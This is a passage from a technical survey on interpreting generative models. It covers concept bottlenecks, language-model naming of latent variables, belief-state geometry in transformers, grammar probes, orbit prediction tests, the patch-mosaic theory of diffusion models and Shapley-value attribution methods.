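Each block from $c_1$ to $c_K$ stands for one concept, and $c_0$ holds everything else. The training data are pairs of images that share a concept, such as two objects of the same colour, and training makes that concept's block similar within each pair. Because $T$ is invertible, a researcher can change the colour block, apply $T^{-1}$, and pass the result to the rest of the original model, which needs no retraining.

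Invertibility guarantees that the translation loses nothing, but not that the blocks are the right ones. The growth and stress factors in the gene example also have an invertible translation into rotated factors. The blocks' names depend on the pairs, so if pairs that share a colour usually share a shape as well, the colour block will also contain shape.

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, adapted the concept bottleneck to generators that someone else has already trained. They cut a generator into two parts, $g_1$ and $g_2$, freeze both and insert a small *concept bottleneck autoencoder* (CB-AE) between them. Its encoder $E$ turns the activations $w$ into concept values $c$, such as "smiling" or "not smiling", plus an unlabelled channel of 40 numbers. Its decoder $D$ turns these back into activations for $g_2$:

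$$w = g_1(z), \qquad c = E(w), \qquad x' = g_2(D(c))$$

Training has three aims. First, the rebuilt activations and image should resemble the originals. Second, the concept values should match the labels that an image classifier assigns to the generated image, so training needs no real images. Third, when the training procedure flips a concept at random, the classifier should detect the new value in the resulting image, and the encoder should recover it from the rebuilt activations.

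A user can flip a concept value in the same way when running the model. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the decoder. It searches for a small change to $w$ that makes the encoder predict the desired concept, then passes the changed $w$ straight to $g_2$. Since this method needs only an encoder, they trained a simpler version, the *concept controller*, which predicts concepts but is not part of the generator.

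The table shows their results for StyleGAN2, a GAN for faces. Steering success is the share of images that initially lacked a concept but gained it after the intervention, according to a separate classifier. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values mean better quality.

| Method | Training, GPU-hours | Steering success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
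| Original generator | – | – | 7.66 |
| CB-AE, flipped concept | 14 | 40.3% | 9.65 |
| CB-AE, search | 14 | 61.7% | 7.67 |
| Concept controller, search | 6 | 68.0% | 7.65 |

Ismail and colleagues train a concept bottleneck generator from scratch, which takes about 50 GPU-hours for StyleGAN2 and 240 for a diffusion model. The concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) of Kulkarni and colleagues needs 29.5 hours for the diffusion model. On a smaller GAN for faces, the CB-AE successfully flipped a concept in 47.3% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the older method. On a GAN for birds, the two were about equal, at 20.9% and 21.3%. Kulkarni and colleagues took the older method's success rates from Ismail and colleagues' paper because they could not reproduce them.

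The results in the table rely on classifiers trained with human labels. When CLIP assigned the labels from the concept names alone, steering success with flipped concepts fell from 40.3% to 20.6%. For diffusion models, the CB-AE works only during the later part of denoising, because earlier images are too noisy for it to detect the concepts. The success rate also does not account for side effects. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an edit meant to add a smile counts as a success even if it also changes the hair colour.

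Image quality drops most when the output passes through the bottleneck. Inserting the CB-AE raises the FID from 7.66 to 9.52 even without an intervention. The search avoids this loss by bypassing the decoder, but the image then no longer has to pass through the concept values. The search, the most successful method in the table, is therefore a probe combined with a steering procedure. Inserting the CB-AE also changes the model, so its concept values explain the modified generator and not necessarily the original.

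A concept value in the CB-AE can predict an attribute accurately but give little control over it. In a test with about 100 images per concept, the CB-AE's prediction of whether a face was male or female agreed with the automatic classifier in 100% of cases, but flipping the value to "female" produced a female face in only 17.0%. For smiling, the figures were 92.4% and 65.9%. People recruited online judged the images much as the classifier did, and put the success rate for "female" at 17.7%. Flipping the value may often fail because the 40 unlabelled numbers duplicate its information, which training discourages only indirectly. The search raised the success rate to 42.9%, so the generator could produce many of the requested faces, but flipping the concept value was a poor way to get them.

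### Names from a language model

Kulkarni and colleagues choose the concepts in advance, but someone who explores a model's latent variables has to name the concepts they find. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives this task to GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images. The system changes one latent variable in small steps, decodes each value into an image, and asks GPT-4o what changes across the sequence. GPT-4o can also answer that there is no clear explanation.

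The prompt includes what the designers assumed about the model. If they trained a VAE to have independent latent variables, the system shows GPT-4o two rows of images. The same variable changes in both rows, while the other variables have different values in each. The system tells GPT-4o that both rows show the same pattern of change. For models whose variables belong to groups or depend on a known property, it translates the formulas for those assumptions into similar instructions.

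The system checks a name by sending the same query several times and measuring how similar the answers are. Suppose three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9 (first and second), 0.8 (first and third) and 0.7 (second and third). The first answer has the highest average similarity to the others, 0.85, so it becomes the candidate. If the overall average, here 0.8, is above a set threshold, the system returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No clear explanation". Variables with no recognisable effect can therefore stay unnamed, which is sensible when many latent variables do very little.

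Zhu and colleagues report that including the design assumptions and the consistency check improves the explanations. But consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, if a variable adds glasses and also ages the face, GPT-4o may mention only the glasses every time. The prompt can encourage such mistakes because it presents the designers' assumption as a fact about the images. If training failed to separate the real factors, as it often did for Locatello and colleagues, the two rows may not show the same change.

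The system intervenes on the model by changing the latent variable and observing the result, so the variable does cause the change the system describes in those images. Checking the name would require new images. Someone could ask a second judge to predict from the name alone how the variable will change a face the judge has not seen, then compare the prediction with the generator's output, including any changes the name does not mention.

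## Testing explanations where the data-generating process is known

Anyone can check whether a latent variable adds glasses by looking at more generated faces. It is much harder to check whether a network represents the process behind its training data, because nobody can write down the process that produces photographs or English sentences. Some researchers therefore choose a simple random process and derive the quantities an observer would have to track to predict its output. They then train an ordinary network on samples from that process and look for those quantities in its activations. Because they derive the quantities before training, they can't pick a convenient interpretation after seeing the results.

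### Beliefs about a hidden state

A *hidden Markov model* is a machine that moves between hidden states and prints a symbol at every step. Suppose it has two states. In state 1 it prints *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2, and in state 2 the probabilities are reversed. After each symbol it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state but can calculate the probability of each state. This pair of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*.

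Say the observer starts at (0.5, 0.5) and sees an *a*. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of an *a* in that state, which gives 0.40 and 0.10, or (0.8, 0.2) after rescaling. The machine may then switch, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the new belief is (0.74, 0.26). Another *a* would move it to (0.84, 0.16), and a *b* would move it to (0.43, 0.57). In general,

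$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the belief, written as a row of numbers. The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains, for each pair of states, the probability that a machine in one state prints $x$ and moves to the other. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the denominator rescales the result to a total of 1.

Every string of symbols leads to a belief about the hidden state. With two hidden states, the beliefs lie on a line segment. With three, they lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. The arrangement of these beliefs is the *belief-state geometry* of the process, and anyone who knows the process can compute it without a neural network.

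Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this geometry in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their transformer was small, with four layers and inputs of up to ten tokens. They trained it to predict the output of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, for which the correct beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They then recorded its *residual stream*, the 64 numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output, and fitted a linear map from these numbers to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

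A flexible map might produce a fractal from any activations, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs across inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

These controls show that the activations contain the beliefs, but for Mess3 this result is weaker than it seems. Each hidden state emits its most likely token with probability of about 0.77 and each of the others with probability of about 0.11. If the belief in state 1 is $p$, state 1's most likely token comes next with probability of about $0.11 + 0.66p$. Any network that predicts the next-token probabilities correctly therefore already outputs the beliefs in rescaled form.

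Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process called RRXOR, in which different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the third depends on both, since 0 followed by 1 gives 1, while 1 followed by 1 gives 0. An observer's beliefs must therefore distinguish between the two possible first bits, even though both lead to the same prediction for the second.

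RRXOR has 36 belief states. The distances between their representations in the transformer closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers. They had expected it to be missing from the last layer, where the transformer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next token.

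Theory does not strictly require this result. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and must carry all the information it will need later in a single state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and recompute what it needs, so Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They also cite a transformer, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear geometry is therefore a finding about what training tends to produce. The evidence for it comes only from probes, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

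*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that builds the geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies the test to Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf language model, prompted with sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs on new tokens far better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. For every process except Mess3, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. Mess3 is an expected exception because its next-token probabilities determine the belief so directly.

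### Grammars with a hidden tree

Sentences contain phrases within phrases, a structure that a *context-free grammar* can describe but a hidden Markov model with a few states cannot. The grammar starts from a root symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with sequences of symbols according to fixed rules, until only tokens remain. The replacements form a tree, with the root at the top and the tokens at the bottom.

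In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used such grammars because textbook algorithms can solve them, so researchers know what to look for. Their main grammars have six rounds of replacement, with three symbols at each level, and use the tokens 1, 2 and 3. They deliberately made the strings long and ambiguous. In one grammar, the tokens 1 2 1 may together come from symbol 9, or 1 2 may come from symbol 8 and the last 1 may belong to whatever follows. Resolving this ambiguity can require information from hundreds of tokens away.

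They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small, about 86 million parameters, on 4.9 billion tokens of strings without the trees. The hardest grammar can produce over $10^{80}$ strings, too many to memorise, yet the better transformers mostly generated valid ones. They then trained a probe to predict, for each token, the symbol above it at each level of the tree. The probe was a linear function of the last layer's activations. It could combine activations from different positions, but only with weights that did not depend on the string's content.

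The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent for the hardest grammar. Level 6 is directly above the tokens, and level 2 is directly below the root.

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| With rotary position encoding | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Attention by position only | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
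| Fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The probe's scores on the network with random weights show how much it can work out by itself. They are well above zero but far below its scores on the trained networks. Near the root of the tree, DeBERTa, which learns to fill in masked tokens, does worse than the generative networks. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that nearby tokens are usually enough to fill a gap, so this task rarely requires the upper part of the tree.

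Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the symbol that produced a part of a string can be identified from the activations at or next to the position where that part ends. These end positions direct extra attention to the nearest earlier end positions, even after subtracting the average attention for each distance. This resembles *dynamic programming*, the standard way to parse such strings. Suppose a rule replaces symbol $a$ with $b$ and $c$. To establish that a stretch of tokens comes from $a$, the algorithm looks for a point that divides it into a stretch from $b$ and one from $c$, using results already stored for both. A transformer working this way at the end of $c$ would need to read the result stored at the end of $b$, which is where the extra attention goes. They conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming.

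Two rows of the table weaken this conclusion. The networks with position-only attention and with uniform attention distribute their attention in the same way for every string, so they cannot attend selectively to the ends of phrases. The probe still recovers the trees from these networks as accurately as from the others, and Allen-Zhu and Li report that both generate strings better than the original GPT-2 design. Attention to the ends of phrases may help the stronger networks, but a network can encode the tree without it. Finding out what this attention contributes would require removing it from a trained network and measuring the effect.

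Encoding the tree also does not make a network robust. Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced symbols at 15% of the positions at the beginning of a string and tested whether the networks could complete it correctly. Networks trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Adding errors to a tenth of the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error.

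### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The grammar networks continued strings, the task they had trained on, but a scientist would want more from a network that had captured the process behind its data. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric rules, but Isaac Newton's laws also gave the force on a planet and applied to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer likewise goes from making predictions to learning the underlying laws.

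A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating each planet's last position.

In Newton's mechanics, a system's *state* consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which together determine their later motion. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network which had organised its knowledge around the state would use it when learning a new task from a few examples. In their test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, they train the network further and examine how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

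The test is easiest to define when there are finitely many states and the new task has yes-or-no answers. The researchers give every state a random answer, train a copy of the network on a small dataset $D$ of examples, and record its answer $\hat m_D(x)$ for new inputs. They repeat this with many datasets and compute

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{same state}\big)$$

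$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

R-IB is high if inputs with the same state get the same answer, and D-IB is high if inputs with different states often get different answers. Both are necessary because a network that always outputs "yes" would have a perfect R-IB. Even an ideal learner would give the same answer to half the pairs with different states by chance, so the scores are rescaled to make 1 perfect performance and 0 the performance of an uninformative network.

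Orbits have continuous states, so Vafa and colleagues used linear functions of the state as the new tasks. They created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, trained a copy of the transformer on each dataset, and compared the copies' predictions with those of an oracle that had direct access to the state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

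They also tested Newton's law directly. The force between a planet and its star is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the others poorly. For a larger test, the researchers trained it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas, among them $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. From the predictions of a simple method that looked up the two most similar known states, it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

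Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and when predictions follow no simple rule, the formula will vary from sample to sample. The five formulas should therefore not be taken as five laws inside the transformer. The results show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, although the data contained enough information for a method that started from the right variables.

One could object that the test was unfair, because a network needs a planet's mass to calculate the force but can predict the orbit without representing it. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly anticipated this. In the large test, the training data included the force at two moments from each test system, so only the distance changed. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both visibly move. Its force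 predictions yielded $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong. Lemos and colleagues (2023) did recover the law of gravitation with a neural network, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

### What the orbit test does not rule out

Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to Othello, a board game in which the state is the position of the tiles. Their transformer learned from lists of moves, and over 99% of its top predictions were legal moves. Its R-IB was 0.703, about the same as for an untrained transformer (0.708), and its D-IB was lower (0.624 against 0.843). This is partly because the trained network tended to group boards that allow the same legal moves. D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves.

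The transformer had still learned something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained it, with more data, to answer questions such as which colour has more tiles. Training on moves beforehand raised its accuracy on that question from 75.4% to 95.6%.

They also claim that networks with better scores on their test learn such tasks better, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without signs, between performance and a combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB). In the published results for the ten Othello networks, the correlations between this score and accuracy on the three tasks are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher combined score tended to be less accurate. Much of this is due to one untrained recurrent network, which has by far the highest combined score because its D-IB is 0.990, and which had the lowest accuracy on two of the three tasks. This problem with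 the combined score doesn't affect the orbit results, but it removes one reason to trust the test as a predictor of performance.

The results of Shai and colleagues and of Vafa and colleagues can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict, because a network can contain information without using it, as in the earlier smile probe example. Training on 100 examples shows whether the network relies on the information when many other patterns would also fit those examples. A transformer could encode a planet's velocity in a form that a probe can read and still generalise from other features.

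### Images assembled from training patches

The training objective of a diffusion model has a known optimal solution, but a model that reached it could only reproduce its training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) asked what keeps real models from reaching this solution.

In the notation used earlier, a noisy image $x_i$ is a mixture of a clean image, scaled by $\bar\alpha_i$, and random noise. Given the training images $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}, \dots$, the best possible estimate of the clean image is their weighted average:

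$$\hat x_0 = \sum_n W_n\, x^{(n)}, \qquad W_n \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - \bar\alpha_i x^{(n)}\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_i^2)}\right)$$

The weight $W_n$ is the probability that the noisy image came from training image $n$. Denoising moves the image towards training images with high weights, which makes it more similar to them and raises their weights further. This feedback soon leaves a single training image with almost all the weight.

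A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which imposes two limits. The first is *locality*: each pixel's estimate depends only on a patch of pixels around it. The second is *translation equivariance*: shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, so the network has no direct information about where in the image a patch lies. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best solution under both limits. It has the same form as the formula above, but each pixel gets its own weights, found by comparing the patch around it with every patch of the same size from anywhere in the training images. Each pixel then moves towards the central pixels of the patches that match best.

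The paper's simplest example has two training images, one all white and one all black. If white is 1, black is −1 and $\bar\alpha_i = 0.6$, the formula gives white a weight of 0.87 when the nine pixels of a 3×3 patch add up to 1, and gives black the same weight when they add up to −1. The perfect solution would add up all the pixels and turn the whole image white or black. The local version decides separately for each pixel, so one corner can turn white while another turns black. It can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its 3×3 patch.

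Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if denoising converges, every pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. The resulting image is a mosaic of patches from different training images, so it can be original as a whole.

Their formulas require no training, so the researchers could start the formulas and a trained network from the same noise and compare the images pixel by pixel. They used two types of convolutional network, ResNet and UNet, and four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR10), and faces (CelebA). The table gives the median r² between predicted and generated images, where 1 is perfect agreement.

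| Images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The UNet's figure for faces comes from a version of the theory in which a patch can match only training patches from the same position. The paper's abstract reports slightly higher values, from 0.94 to 0.96, for the best network on each dataset.

The theory predicts individual images that nobody has generated before, and few explanations of generative models pass a test this strict. It also explains why the networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs, a familiar flaw that the formulas reproduced when given the same noise. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the image may develop into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

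The theory depends partly on the trained networks, however. Kamb and Ganguli had to choose a patch size for each stage of denoising, and they calibrated it to the networks, whose patches shrink from large to small. The theory also describes only networks without attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect one another directly. For a CIFAR10 model with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the perfect solution that reproduces training images. In many cases, the model with attention seemed to turn the theory's mosaic into a recognisable object.

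### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. But a UNet's layers can combine information from the entire image, so its design does not force it to use small patches. Lukoianov, Yuan, Solomon and Sitzmann instead attribute locality to the statistics of the data in their 2025 paper *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, cited by the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026).

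A two-pixel example shows how this could happen. Each pixel's clean value has variance 1, and noise of variance 1 is added to both. The best linear estimate of the first pixel's clean value is a weighted sum of the two noisy values. If the clean values have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbouring pixels might, the weights are 0.37 for the first pixel and 0.28 for the second. If the correlation is only 0.1, as distant pixels might have, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. Distant pixels therefore contribute little to the best estimate, even though nothing excludes them. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, even a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.04, compared with 0.95 for the pixel itself. This matches the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli measured.

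*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also observes that real data often have a local structure, and uses ideas from physics to study when local denoising is possible. The two accounts of locality lead to different predictions. If locality comes from the network's design, a less restricted network trained on the same photographs should not be local. If it comes from the data, the patch mosaic would describe photographs as much as a type of network, and the less restricted network should remain largely local. A convolutional network with a wide enough view should then stop being local on images whose distant pixels are strongly correlated.

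### From artificial to natural data

Experiments on artificial data can refute general claims. The orbit experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without generalising according to the underlying law. Positive results are harder to extend to natural data. The work on hidden Markov models and grammars shows that ordinary training can produce representations of a hidden process, but not that it does so when the data is English.

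Researchers have no process for English from which to derive the right answer. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can represent any source of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states and rules that change over time. Saying that text comes from such a model therefore rules nothing out and doesn't tell researchers which states a probe should find. Grammars are more specific, but *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) notes that probabilistic grammars are in general too complicated to solve mathematically. Allen-Zhu and Li chose layered grammars partly because they give clean results. They also found that a network with only about 100,000 parameters can learn a grammar extracted from English sentences, so most of what makes English hard to predict must lie outside such a grammar.

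Size is another obstacle. The processes in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five hidden states, which fit easily into 64 dimensions. A probability for every combination of the twenty binary concepts mentioned earlier would not fit into a large language model's residual stream. If the concepts were independent given the text, twenty probabilities would be enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers learn representations with separate parts like these, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to agents that exchange information, where each agent's belief is a component of the belief about the whole system. Topics, authors and intentions are not independent in real text, so a model would have to approximate. The theory for small processes does not specify which information the model would discard.

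Kamb and Ganguli's account avoids these problems because it starts from the training images and needs no description of the data-generating process. It therefore already works on real photographs, but it also explains a picture of a horse by patches of other pictures, without using the concept of a horse. The formula also requires a lot of computation. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels, so each pixel's surroundings must be compared with up to 51 million patches at every step, and commercial image generators train on far larger collections.

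Scientific data lie between these extremes, because researchers often have a hypothesis about part of the process. A biologist could propose a set of cell states and use the method of Vafa and colleagues to test whether a network trained on gene expression generalises according to them. If it does not, these states are the wrong description of the network, but the test offers little help in choosing another set.

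## Attributing an output to parts of the input

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for a model's output among parts of its input, such as genes, pixels or words. A biologist who has no hypothesis about a cell's hidden states can still use it to try to find out which input genes affected a network's prediction. Researchers designed most attribution methods for models that return a single number, such as the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. Generative models can help with attribution by producing realistic replacements for parts of another model's input. Researchers can also try to attribute a generative model's own output to the words of its prompt.

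### The Shapley value

One of the most popular methods comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributes. To apply it to a model, treat the features as players and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

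$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \big[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $S_i^R$ contains the features revealed before feature $i$. The values add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its output when no feature is known. This is the only division of credit that has this property, gives equal credit to features that contribute equally, gives none to a feature that never changes $v$, and gives each feature the sum of its separate credits when two games are added together.

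These guarantees apply to any $v$, but they don't determine which $v$ to use for a given model. A network that takes 784 pixels cannot run on 300 of them, so the other 484 need values. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews three common ways to fill in missing features: using a fixed reference value such as zero, drawing them from the data without regard to the known features (*marginal* filling-in), or drawing them from their distribution given the known features (*conditional* filling-in).

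### Inputs the model never saw

Fixed values are simple but often unrealistic. A grey patch in a photograph has sharp edges that no real object would produce. A gene expression value of zero means the gene is silent, which is itself information about the cell. Random tokens turn a sentence into nonsense. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output may change because the replacement is strange rather than because the feature is missing. Steerling-8B's masks partly avoid this problem.

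Marginal filling-in uses real values, but it can combine them in unrealistic ways. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the resulting errors on artificial data with 20 features. In a normal record, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite bit. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation would give those five features the most credit. With marginal filling-in, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Replacing some of a record's readings with another record's often creates a mismatch, so the calculation itself produced outliers. Conditional filling-in made far fewer errors.

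### Two features that are always equal

An example shows why conditional filling-in is controversial. Suppose two features are always equal, and both are 0 in half of the records and 1 in the other half. A model uses only the first feature, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Its output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and its average output is 0.5, so the credit to divide between the features is the difference, 0.5.

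If only the first feature is known, the output is 1. The rules disagree only about $v(\{2\})$, the output when only the second feature is known. There are two possible orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - v(\{2\}))\big], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(v(\{2\}) - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big]$$

Marginal filling-in draws the first feature independently of the second, so it is 0 or 1 with equal chance and $v(\{2\}) = 0.5$. Conditional filling-in draws the first feature given the second, and because the features always match, the first must be 1 and $v(\{2\}) = 1$.

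In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) propose another rule, which sets the known features by intervening in the world and lets their effects on other features follow. Setting the second feature to 1 also changes the first to 1 if the second causes the first, but does not affect the first if the first causes the second.

| Filling-in | $v(\{2\})$ | Credit for feature 1 | Credit for feature 2 |
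|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, feature 2 causes feature 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### True to the model or true to the data

The example adapts one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which argues that only marginal filling-in explains the model. The paper distinguishes the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into a program. Those numbers cause the output, and a user can change any one of them without changing the others, even if the features they represent are related in the world. In the example, conditional filling-in gives half of the credit to a number that the model never reads. The popular SHAP software had used marginal filling-in as an approximation to conditional filling-in, but Janzing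 and colleagues consider marginal filling-in more correct.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model, because the bank's model made the decision. They trained a linear model of default risk on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal values than with conditional ones. This result follows almost directly from the design. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is

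$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its mean, and this is exactly how much the score changes when someone sets the feature to its mean.

A biologist uses the model only to learn about cells. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that uses few features and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, which may be the wrong one. Conditional values spread credit to the rest of the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by marginal values. Chen and colleagues call this being true to the data. They also found that the elastic net, another linear model, spreads credit over correlated genes even without conditional values, so a better choice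 of model can provide some of the same benefit.

However, "the data" can mean either the records or the process that produced them, and conditional values describe only associations in the records. They assign credit to a gene that is merely correlated with a causal one. In the example with two equal features, each feature gets 0.25 regardless of which causes the other, because the records would be the same either way.

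Causal values distinguish the two, but they require knowledge of the causal relations. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature. On two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, marginal values give the same explanation, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Causal values can credit the season for its effect on the temperature. Another version considers only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If feature 2 causes feature 1 in the example, this version gives feature 2 all of the credit, even though the model never uses it.

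Conditional values can also help when auditing a model. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex was switched. The new network made the same predictions as the original for over 98.5% of people, but marginal values gave sex zero credit. Conditional values were similar for both networks, which shows that the new network's predictions still track sex, probably through related features. But conditional values can't show whether the network infers a person's sex from those features or relies on something like working hours that happens to differ between men and women.

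The terminology makes the dispute harder to follow. Chen and colleagues call marginal values "interventional", while Heskes and colleagues use interventions to define causal values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. It lists Frye and colleagues among the supporters of the interventional approach, although they argue for the conditional one.

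### Generative models as a source of replacements

Conditional filling-in requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. Researchers can estimate this by counting matching records when there are only two binary features, but with hundreds of pixels, hardly any two records agree on the known part, so they use a generative model instead.

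Frye and colleagues trained a VAE with a second encoder, $r(z|x_S)$, that receives only the known features $x_S$ and learns to match the latent codes that the ordinary encoder assigns to the whole record. The decoder turns these codes into complete records $x'$:

$$\hat p(x'|x_S) = \int p(x'|z)\, r(z|x_S)\, dz$$

Averaging the explained model's output over these records gives an estimate of $v(S)$. Frye and colleagues measured the estimate's quality by its squared difference from the model's output for the full record. The exact conditional average would minimise this error but not reduce it to zero, because the known features do not fully determine the output. Frye and colleagues also tested a *surrogate*, a network trained to predict the model's output directly from the known features.

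| Data | Marginal filling-in | VAE | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

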